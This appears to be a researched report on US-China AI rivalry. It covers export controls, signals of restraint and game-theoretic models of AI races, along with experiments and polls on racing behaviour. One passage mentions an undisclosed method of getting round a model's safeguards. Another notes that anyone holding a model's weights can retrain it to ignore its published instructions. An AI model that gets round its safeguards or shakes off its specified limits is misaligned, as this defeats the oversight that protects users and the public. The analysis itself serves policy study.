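Selling chips to a rival reassures it only if a hostile state would have refused to sell them. A government that wanted to keep China dependent on American technology would also have allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips there, and so would one that just wanted the money. *U.S. to allow Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025) describes an earlier debate in Washington over whether American chip makers would keep their global lead by selling to China or by withholding chips. Both sides wanted to keep the lead, so a Chinese official could reasonably have seen the permission as another way of pursuing it.

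Washington can also withdraw permission to sell a chip, as it did with the H20. A Chinese developer that builds its systems around American chips has more to lose from the next reversal than one that never bought them. An offer of chips can therefore make Beijing feel more exposed, even if the offer is sincere.

Beijing may learn more about Trump than about the United States from his choices. Shortly before the November rule, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned because of a scandal, and Trump then lobbied the company to bring him back. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that this was "a huge victory" for China because it showed that Trump believes in technology exports to China whatever other people in Washington want. This is evidence of Trump's views, but Congress and the next president may not share them.

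Washington could make a more convincing concession by doing something it could not reverse, such as selling China enough of the best American chips to close the gap in computing power. A state seeking domination would be very unlikely to do that, but most peaceful states would also refuse, because the sale would help a hostile China as much as a friendly one. In general, the concessions that most reassure a rival are also the most dangerous if the rival turns out to be an aggressor.

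Beijing's patience is no more conclusive. China gives up little by pausing its mineral export controls, and the extension of the pause may last only until 10 January, when other parts of the trade truce expire. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if the next American restriction on chips goes further. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so American officials will remember that Beijing can reimpose the controls, even if it never does.

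### Messages meant for someone else

Foreign governments also read statements that politicians make to voters and companies make to investors. On the day the Commerce Department released the November rule, John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on competition with China, called China "our foremost enemy" and said the rule would protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The bureau's own announcement contains neither phrase. A Chinese analyst trying to work out the rule's purpose has to decide whether the bureau left out that aim to be tactful or Moolenaar added it himself.

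Moolenaar does not control export policy, and American politicians gain from sounding tough on China. An analyst who knows this will discount what he said, but shouldn't discount it completely, because a slogan can limit what the politicians who use it do later. A president who has promised to win the race may lose support among voters by agreeing to slow down. Such a promise probably constrains a government more than a promise of restraint does, since voters are more likely to punish a leader for letting a rival win than for breaking a promise to that rival. CSET warns that signals can be "inadvertently costly", and race slogans may be an example.

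Comparisons with the Manhattan Project are even easier to misread. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. An American who uses the phrase may mean only a large and urgent public effort, as Kyle Chan did when he applied it to China's chip industry. But the original project was a secret effort to build a weapon, which the United States used. A foreign defence ministry would be careless to ignore that meaning, but it would also be wrong to treat the recommendation as a decision, because the commission can't start a programme.

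Companies cause a similar problem when they announce that they intend to build AI that outperforms people at most mental work. The announcement may attract investors and staff, while a foreign government takes it as part of a national plan. Patell and Guest recall that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go program, as a sign of American state power, although it was built by London-based Google DeepMind. The suspicion has some basis, since the Pentagon has awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

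The US order of 12 June 2026 barring foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might have shown foreign observers that Anthropic and the government were separate actors. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all its customers, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The government's letter did not specify the security concern, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026), a Reuters report, also notes. Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored access around 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls without ever explaining them.

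The order cost a leading American company almost three weeks of business with its best models, yet other governments learned very little from it. They could agree with Zhou Hongyi that it was an attempt to monopolise powerful AI, or they could attribute it to a sudden worry about safety or a quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had earlier labelled a supply-chain risk. When a government does not explain an expensive decision, its rivals have to guess the reason, and they will usually choose one that fits what they already believe.

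Open-weight releases are harder to fake than speeches, because nobody can recall a model after publishing it. A state that planned to dominate others through AI would be unlikely to let its companies give away their strongest models. Chinese developers have often done this, which is some evidence against a secret drive for AGI. But most of these models were months behind the American frontier, so releasing them gave the developers' strongest competitors little new and won users around the world. A similar release by the leading company would be a much stronger signal. But it would also give dangerous abilities to anyone who wanted them, so a responsible leader might refuse even if it had no plans to dominate others.

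### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest propose that the United States combine several modest measures, since none would be convincing alone. The table sorts some of them by what a rival could check.

| Measure | A rival could see | A rival could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge to respect other states' sovereignty | The pledge and who made it | Whether a later president would keep it |
| Law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike | The text of the law | Covert action that the president reports to only a few members |
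| Respect for sovereignty written into AI models' published instructions | The instructions, and how public models behave | Secret models, or copies that someone has retrained |
| Stricter oversight of secret weapons programmes | The change of policy | The programmes themselves |
| Officials with a record of restraint | Their careers and statements | How they would act with overwhelming power |
| AI chips kept in another country | The chips, and the host's control over them | Other chips hidden at home |

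Rivals can observe American laws and promises much more easily than American models, but even the laws have gaps. A 2014 bill, for example, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-driven first strike might take less than a week and involve no service members.

*Model specifications*, the published instructions for AI models, are a weak signal of restraint because developers can't yet make models follow them reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train it to ignore them. To be reassured, a rival would also have to know that the United States had no secret model without such limits, which is much harder to establish than the behaviour of a model it can test.

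Keeping chips abroad comes closest to creating a penalty that a powerful state would feel. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. This is a form of *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable as security. Chinese companies have ended up in a similar position by renting compute in places where American rules can cut them off. They did this to get chips, not to reassure anyone, but it gave Washington something to withhold if China behaved badly. The November rule uses up some of that leverage.

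More ambitious ideas include weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and military data centres that shut down automatically if their owner strikes first. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure it should. An enemy might also trick the system into disarming its owner.

They are more optimistic about ordinary reassurance, because a rival is unlikely to be certain that it faces domination. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival rates the harm of losing its sovereignty at 100 and the harm of war at 30, so it attacks if it sees more than a 30% chance of being dominated. It thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get one, and an 80% chance that the United States would use it. The chance of domination is then 0.6 ×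 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%, so the rival attacks. If American restraint lowers the 80% to 70%, the chance of domination falls to about 29% and the rival holds back. If the rival were certain of the first two points, restraint would have to lower the 80% to below 30%.

That makes restraint look more practical, but it also means some measures could backfire. If the Pentagon announced new safeguards for AI-derived secret weapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were close. The rival would then raise its estimate that a decisive advantage was possible, while lowering its estimate that the United States would abuse one. In the example, raising the first estimate from 60% to 70% would cancel the whole benefit. Patell and Guest think the gains would probably outweigh this risk, because new oversight rules are only weak evidence of a decisive weapon.

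Patell and Guest also leave open how China could make similar commitments. Some of the American measures would be less convincing in China, since a duty to consult the legislature constrains leaders less in a one-party state. A government that practises restraint may also not find out in time whether its rival believes it. They therefore recommend continuing diplomatic contact. Private assurances are weak evidence of what the speaker will do with overwhelming power, but regular meetings could show American officials whether the other side was still considering an attack.

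## Formal models of how information about a rival changes a race

Economists and political scientists who have modelled technology races mathematically find that better information about a rival only sometimes makes a race safer. It can help: the United States might have built fewer missiles around 1960 if it had known how few the Soviet Union had, and a government that could see its rival slowing down would find it easier to slow down too. But in several of their models, rivals who know more about each other take bigger risks.

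### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, which is how quickly it could build the AI without precautions, and chooses a level of *safety* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance that its AI causes a disaster for everyone.

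*Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity, and a disaster at 0. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at an enmity of 0.4, a rival's success is 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the two are equally bad.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every team's. They thought the first was close to the truth in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard powerful AI would be to build.

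Suppose two teams have full information, so both know that the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing safety below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the laggard, where *e* is the enmity. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1.

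At an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.3 gives a safety of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster, while a gap of 0.8 lowers that chance to 20%. If enmity falls to 0.5, a leader with a gap of 0.3 can raise safety to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. Bova and colleagues use the same rule to show that a promise to share the winner's profits could make a race safer, because losing would then matter less.

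Suppose the leader's analysts mistake a gap of 0.8 for one of 0.3, an error similar to one American forecasters made around 1960. The leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk to win a race it could have won with a 20% risk. Better intelligence would remove 50 percentage points of risk, which supports the ordinary view that knowing more about a rival is good.

But information can also reveal that the rival is close behind. To see which effect is larger, we have to average over all possible gaps. Armstrong and colleagues assume that any capability between 0 and some maximum is equally likely. A high maximum means that teams tend to differ a lot in capability, so cutting corners makes less difference to who wins. The table uses their formulas to give the average chance of disaster with two teams.

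| Enmity | Maximum capability | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning whatever its real strength. A slight reduction in its safety improves that chance, but also raises the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. With two teams, these effects balance when safety equals the maximum capability divided by twice the enmity, which gives 0.5 in the first row and complete safety in the others. A team that learns it is weak has much more reason to reduce its safety.

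Whether teams should also learn about each other is less clear. If each team knows only its own capability, the race is dangerous when the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak, whereas if all capabilities are public, it is dangerous when the top two teams are close. When capabilities vary widely, the top two are much more likely to be close than all the teams are to be weak, so public information makes the race more dangerous. It makes the race safer when enmity is low and the range of capabilities is narrow, as in the third row.

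Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the teams would often be "better off not knowing". They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which the model doesn't include. Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk under full information in the first row rises from 67% to 83%.

### How much a small lead matters

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states developing a dangerous military technology. They call a race *decisive* if a small lead in performance, meaning capability minus safety, greatly raises the chance of winning. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning at a decisiveness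 of 1, 73% at 5 and 88% at 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

A state may know neither side's capabilities, only its own, or both sides'. Making capabilities public has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little chance of winning and the leader has little to fear, but states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead.

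The second effect is easiest to calculate for two states with equal capabilities. Decisiveness is *m*, and both choose safety *s*. If one state reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 times that amount, and winning rather than losing is worth *es*. The reduction also adds to the risk of disaster in the half of cases in which the state wins anyway. The gain and the cost balance when *mes*/4 = 1/2, so *s* = 2/(*me*), or 1 if that is larger. Solving the equations for unequal states as well, with an enmity of 0.9, gives these chances of disaster:

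| Gap in capability, known to both | Decisiveness 5 | Decisiveness 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 27% |

A wide gap makes the race much safer at either level of decisiveness. But states that know they are evenly matched become much more cautious when the race is less decisive, because cutting corners then gains them less. Caution increases more slowly among states that know only their own capability, since some of them are weak and keep taking risks to try to catch a rival that may be far ahead. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, also with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. Knowing nothing is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

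They expect races to become more decisive as researchers work out how to build the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and they were spending heavily and keeping their results secret. If AI follows the same pattern, openness about capabilities is most helpful early and can become harmful later.

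People disagree about how decisive the AI race is. A government that thinks more chips reliably produce better models, and that better models quickly produce power, should consider the race very decisive. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries need decades to reorganise around a new technology, a lead of a few months matters much less, and disclosure is safer. The model can't show which view is right, because decisiveness is one of its assumptions.

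Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons | High risk: the race for ICBMs |
| **Public capabilities** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: states that accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 without provoking a race. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had allowed to fall behind. The United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik.

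The ICBM case fits the model less well. In the model, a state that doesn't know its rival's capability still knows the true range of possibilities, but American analysts had a false idea of that range, which Khrushchev encouraged. The danger also came mainly from building too many missiles, not from neglecting safety to finish first. The case still supports the practical point Emery-Xu and colleagues draw from it, that credible Soviet disclosure might have calmed the race. But disclosure would have required Moscow to admit that it had only four launchers. The model leaves out this problem because its states don't choose what to reveal.

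### Laggards that gamble

A state that learns it is behind may keep racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models races between states in which each state always knows how advanced the other is. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology now or wait to understand it better. Waiting makes a disaster less likely but gives the rival time to win.

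A simplified version shows when a laggard will gamble. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −*e*, where *e* is enmity. Suppose the leader will certainly win if the laggard waits. If the laggard deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a 50% chance of achieving nothing and then losing. Deploying is therefore worth −0.2 − 0.5*e*, which is better than −*e* if enmity is above 0.4. A weaker laggard, with the same risk of disaster but only a 10% chance of winning, would gamble only if enmity were above 0.67. At an enmity of 0.6, only the stronger laggard would gamble.

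Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, catching up lowers the risk, because the laggard no longer needs to gamble to have a chance of winning. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak, catching up raises the risk. To judge whether the gap makes the race safer, an official who learns that China is eight months behind would also need to know how bad China's leaders think losing would be, and whether taking risks would give them a real chance of winning.

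Sharing safety research can backfire for a similar reason. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can build if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, a laggard holds back. Above 20%, neither state deploys its most powerful version before one of them has fully mastered the technology. An improvement that cut the chance of disaster per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk, although large enough improvements still make the race safer.

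### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

A government considering a slowdown needs to know what its rival is doing as well as how strong it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. Improvements raise a company's own profits and lower its rival's, but they can also trigger a disaster that ends both companies' profits, a risk that lasts until both have stopped.

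If each company immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival were standing still. A company that reaches this point knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. Information helps here because each company can respond to the other's restraint. In the earlier models by Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's groups, each side chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't respond.

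Delay in noticing that a rival has stopped weakens this mechanism. In the worked example from *Racing to Ruin*, disaster occurs after one unit of time on average if the companies keep racing. Racing forever is worth 1.18 to each company, and stopping together immediately is worth 10. Stopping first is worth 4.7 if the rival takes one unit of time on average to notice, but only 0.96 if it takes 30. It is better than racing forever only if the average delay is less than 15. With longer delays, racing forever may be each company's best response to the other doing the same, although outcomes in which both stop are still possible.

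At that threshold, an average delay of 15, the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing before disaster strikes. Yet stopping is still as good as racing, because a safe future is worth so much more than a doomed race. If the danger were lower or the prize for stopping together were smaller, the average delay would have to be shorter for stopping to match racing.

When news does travel fast, both companies may wait too long to stop, because each would like the other to stop first. The expected delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the time it takes to notice that the other has stopped.

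Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Many Americans believe this about China. The example gives a strange result when each company thinks there is only an 8.3% chance that the other is willing to stop.

| Average time before a company learns that its rival has stopped | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 3 | Willing companies may stop at once, or may race for ever |
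| 1 | They always race for ever |
| 0.5 | A company can gain by stopping first, though racing for ever is still possible |

As companies learn of each other's actions faster, cooperation first breaks down and then becomes possible again. If two companies agree to stop on a set date, each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Waiting for confirmation is dangerous when news is slow, but it carries little risk when news is fast, and if both companies wait, neither stops. A company gains by stopping first only when news travels faster still, because a willing rival will then soon follow.

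With these numbers, better monitoring destroys cooperation only if each side puts the chance that its rival is willing to cooperate between roughly 7% and 12%, so this result does not show that rivals should avoid monitoring each other. If each side puts that chance at 50%, an average delay of 0.5 leaves at most a 0.7% chance that two willing companies race forever. Someone who sees at least a one in eight chance that China would reciprocate an American slowdown is above the range where monitoring does harm, although different payoffs would shift that range.

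### Secret progress between releases

Companies can usually restart a project after pausing it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. In the model, safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible only when the best AI gets ahead of it. The companies are *pacing* if neither lets its AI get ahead of safety research.

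If the danger is low, only racing lasts, because the profits from a lead outweigh the risk. If it is high, pacing can last, and it is no longer in each company's interest to always race. In between, either can last, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in an assurance game.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider AI that a company has built but not yet released. A company could race in secret while its rival kept pacing, and the rival would find out only when the new AI was released. The longer the company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build.

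The growth, profit and discount figures from one of their examples, combined with a constant risk of disaster, determine how much secrecy would make pacing break down. If the risk is 0.8 per unit of time, a company that keeps pacing earns 0.4, while one that races in secret for a period *L* earns 0.435 − 0.078 × e^(−2.3*L*), where e is about 2.718. If the rival found out immediately, racing would earn only 0.357. If progress can stay hidden for more than about 0.35 units of time, racing earns more than pacing and the cooperation breaks down. Other levels of risk give different limits.

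| Risk of disaster per unit of time once AI is ahead of safety | Longest secrecy that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None: pacing fails even without secrecy |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any length |

The units are arbitrary, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many months real companies could keep a model secret. Transparency about unreleased models makes the most difference when the danger is moderate, because companies race when the danger is low enough even if they can see everything, and can pace despite long delays when the danger is high enough. Persuading a rival that AI is dangerous and letting it see one's unreleased models are therefore partial substitutes.

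Both companies also have to agree on the danger. If one thinks the risk is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.4, the second will race no matter how much the first reveals. Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse that case, because the companies in their model know the true risk.

### Warnings that reveal progress

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may want to warn people who can defend against it. But competitors also learn from the warning that the developer has built something powerful. Haotian Ding of Renmin University studies this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026).

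In his numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that find such evidence are ahead in their research. A rival gains by accelerating if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the laboratory is ahead, so if every laboratory had to publish, the rival would accelerate after every warning. But publication is voluntary, and laboratories that are ahead lose more when a rival accelerates, so they stay silent more often. At one level of reward for publishing, 18% of them publish, compared with 28% of the others. After a warning, the rival then estimates the chance that the laboratory is ahead as (0.7 × 0.18) / (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.28), or 60%. This makes it indifferent between accelerating and not, and it accelerates after 61% of warnings.

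A warning still reduces risk on average. It helps defenders cut the chance of an accident by three percentage points, while a rival that speeds up in response adds four, so the warning reduces risk as long as the rival speeds up less than 75% of the time. A larger reward for publishing can undo the benefit by making the rival speed up more often. At the higher reward in the example, the rival always speeds up, and each warning adds one percentage point of risk. Without any outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce risk in Ding's model, because a laboratory publishes only if it gains more from the protection than it loses from the added competition.

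Ding's remedy is a second, confidential channel to the defenders. Although this channel reaches fewer defenders, in the example it reduces the rival's response to a public warning from 61% to 8% and makes the overall reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview inspired the model but doesn't confirm it. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. He has better evidence that companies respond to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Zhou Hongyi's call for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos also fits the model, although he was selling a product at the time.

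In Ding's model, a confidential report protects a laboratory because its rival never learns of it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up part of that protection when they announced weaknesses in cryptography, even without giving details. But news of progress can also discourage a rival if the lead looks impossible to close.

### Why the results differ

The models disagree partly because they hide different things from the players and give them different ways to respond.

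| Model | Players | What a player may not know | How often players choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Development teams | Capabilities | Once |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | States | Capabilities | Once |
| Stafford and colleagues | States | Neither side's knowledge is hidden | Every period |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Companies | Whether the rival has stopped, or ever would | Until each stops for good |
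| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Companies | The rival's recent, unreleased progress | Continuously |
| Ding | Laboratories | How advanced the other laboratory is | Once each, in turn |

Learning that a rival is close can make a race more dangerous when the only response is to hurry. It usually helps to learn that a rival has slowed down, because the other side can slow down in return and speed up again if the rival cheats. A government can therefore be partly open. For example, it might let a rival check how fast it is training new models while keeping the models' abilities secret, although this is hard if the amount of computing power reveals those abilities.

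Fudenberg and Koh think both of their models may apply to competition between the United States and China. Their basic mechanism should carry over, since governments can also answer restraint with restraint. But a company usually has to release its AI to make money from it, which reveals what it has built. An army can use a model for years without releasing it, so states could keep secrets from each other for much longer than companies could. States may also be harder to reassure because they fear domination as well as lost profits. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival win (enmity above 1).

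States may be easier to restrain than companies in one respect, because governments have more reason to consider the harm a disaster would do to society. The companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the companies also counted the harm to society. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster. In their model, though, a democracy that faces a less careful rival becomes less careful itself.

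### Mistaken beliefs about a rival's beliefs

Although these models include uncertainty, none allows a government to be badly wrong about what it faces. Players know the rules, the payoffs and the true probabilities, and each knows that the others know them too, whereas American and Chinese officials have no such shared knowledge. Even the companies in *Racing to Ruin* that doubt each other's willingness to stop estimate its probability correctly, and each knows the other's estimate.

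A small change to the first model shows how much this matters. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a true gap of 0.3. If both know the gap, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, the laggard chooses 0, and the chance of disaster is 70%. The solution holds only if the laggard chooses 0, because if it were any more careful, the leader could be more careful too and still win.

Suppose the leader wrongly thinks it is ahead by 0.8 and chooses a safety of 0.8. A laggard that assumes the leader knows the true gap still chooses 0. It wins unexpectedly, and disaster is certain because it took no precautions. A laggard that knows about the leader's mistake can win with a safety just below 0.5, which lowers the chance of disaster to about 50%. The laggard's false second-order belief therefore roughly doubles the risk, even though the leader makes the same mistake in both cases.

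Emery-Xu and colleagues note that their results could also change with what each state thinks its rival believes. A state that doesn't see the race as decisive might still cut corners if it thinks its rival sees it that way, because it will expect the rival to hurry. If American officials wrongly think China's leaders regard AI as decisive, they could therefore take risks even though neither government believes a small lead would settle the race.

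## Experiments and simulation games

Formal models show what rivals would do if they calculated correctly and knew the rules. Researchers can also put people in a simplified race and watch how they react to a rival. The experiment closest to the models suggests that people respond more to what their rival just did than to the danger they face themselves.

### A race for £2

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Their main analysis covers 338 of them, 44% of whom were from South Africa.

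Each participant played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

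At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. Players who lost the race did not face this risk. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

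After each round, the players saw both sides' choices, earnings, risk and progress, so they never had to guess who was ahead. The table shows each player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, calculated from the rules, and how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
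| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn about an eighth as much as two Safe players, yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They later added the 10% group, where people did take more risks.

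They had also expected people who like risk to choose Unsafe more often. Before the race, each participant picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. If a participant had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe, the estimates imply a 65–70% chance after the rival played Unsafe. But the researchers had planned to use a kind of statistical model that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others overall. In that kind of model, the figure is only 57%, and the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

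The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need retesting with new participants.

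### Why a small deficit can matter

The rules do give a player who is behind a strong reason to take risks. Suppose that the maximum risk is 60% and both players know that the ninth round is the last. Both have always chosen Safe, except that one of them chose Unsafe once and is now half a step ahead. These are their expected earnings from the whole race:

| Player and final choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
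|---|---|---|
| Behind, Safe | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Behind, Unsafe | 56 | 9.6 |
| Ahead, Safe | 103 | 56 |
| Ahead, Unsafe | 97 | 97 |

The player who is behind should choose Unsafe whatever the rival does. If the rival chooses Safe, Unsafe wins the trailing player half the prize, with less than a 7% chance of losing it. If the rival also chooses Unsafe, the trailing player loses the race but runs no risk. Cautious and reckless people would therefore make the same choice, which may explain why attitude to risk predicted so little. For the leader, Safe is the better choice only if the rival is more than about 87% likely to play Safe.

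Participants in the experiment did not know which round would be the last, so their choices were less clear-cut than in this calculation. The calculation also shows that, under the experiment's rules, recklessness can hurt a player only if that player wins the race. In reality, a country that lost an AI race could still suffer from an accident with its own AI, and so could everyone else. The experiment left out harm to others. A real country that is behind therefore has more reason to be careful than a player who is behind in the game, though it may also have much more to lose by coming second.

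Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. Fernández Domingos and Han built a computer model with players who copy their rival's last move. If two such players begin with the same move, Safe or Unsafe, they repeat it for the whole race. If only one begins with Unsafe, they take turns choosing it. Players can therefore keep choosing Unsafe without disliking safety.

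### Telling Americans about China

Nobody in that experiment was mistaken about the rival's position. An older study came closer to testing how claims about a rival affect people, by giving them different texts about China. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019 by GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, randomly assigned 2,000 American adults to four groups of about 500.

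All four groups read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. One group read nothing more. Another also read that America should stay ahead, with a quotation from a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. A third read that the two countries might deploy military AI they could not control, and that Elon Musk thought competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The fourth read the same warning about losing control, but with Stephen Hawking's view that people could still use AI for the good of the world in place of Musk's. GovAI's *Appendix B* lists the groups' answers.

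| Text | Invest more in military AI | Work hard to cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| No further text | 49% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 46% |
| Risk of war | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

GovAI reports that the text about war reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. This figure appears to be the fall in the average answer, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. The share of participants who agreed fell only from 49% to 46%. This drop in agreement was the only clear effect. The text about a Chinese Manhattan Project did not increase support for military spending, perhaps because all participants had already read about an arms race.

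Support for more military AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperation with China, so respondents did not treat competition and cooperation as opposites.

Polls from 2026 suggest that this is still true. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports strong support for keeping an edge over China. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters were made to choose in an April 2026 poll, most preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead. A president who accepted limits on AI might therefore lose less support than the slogans about winning suggest, although people don't always vote the way they answer polls.

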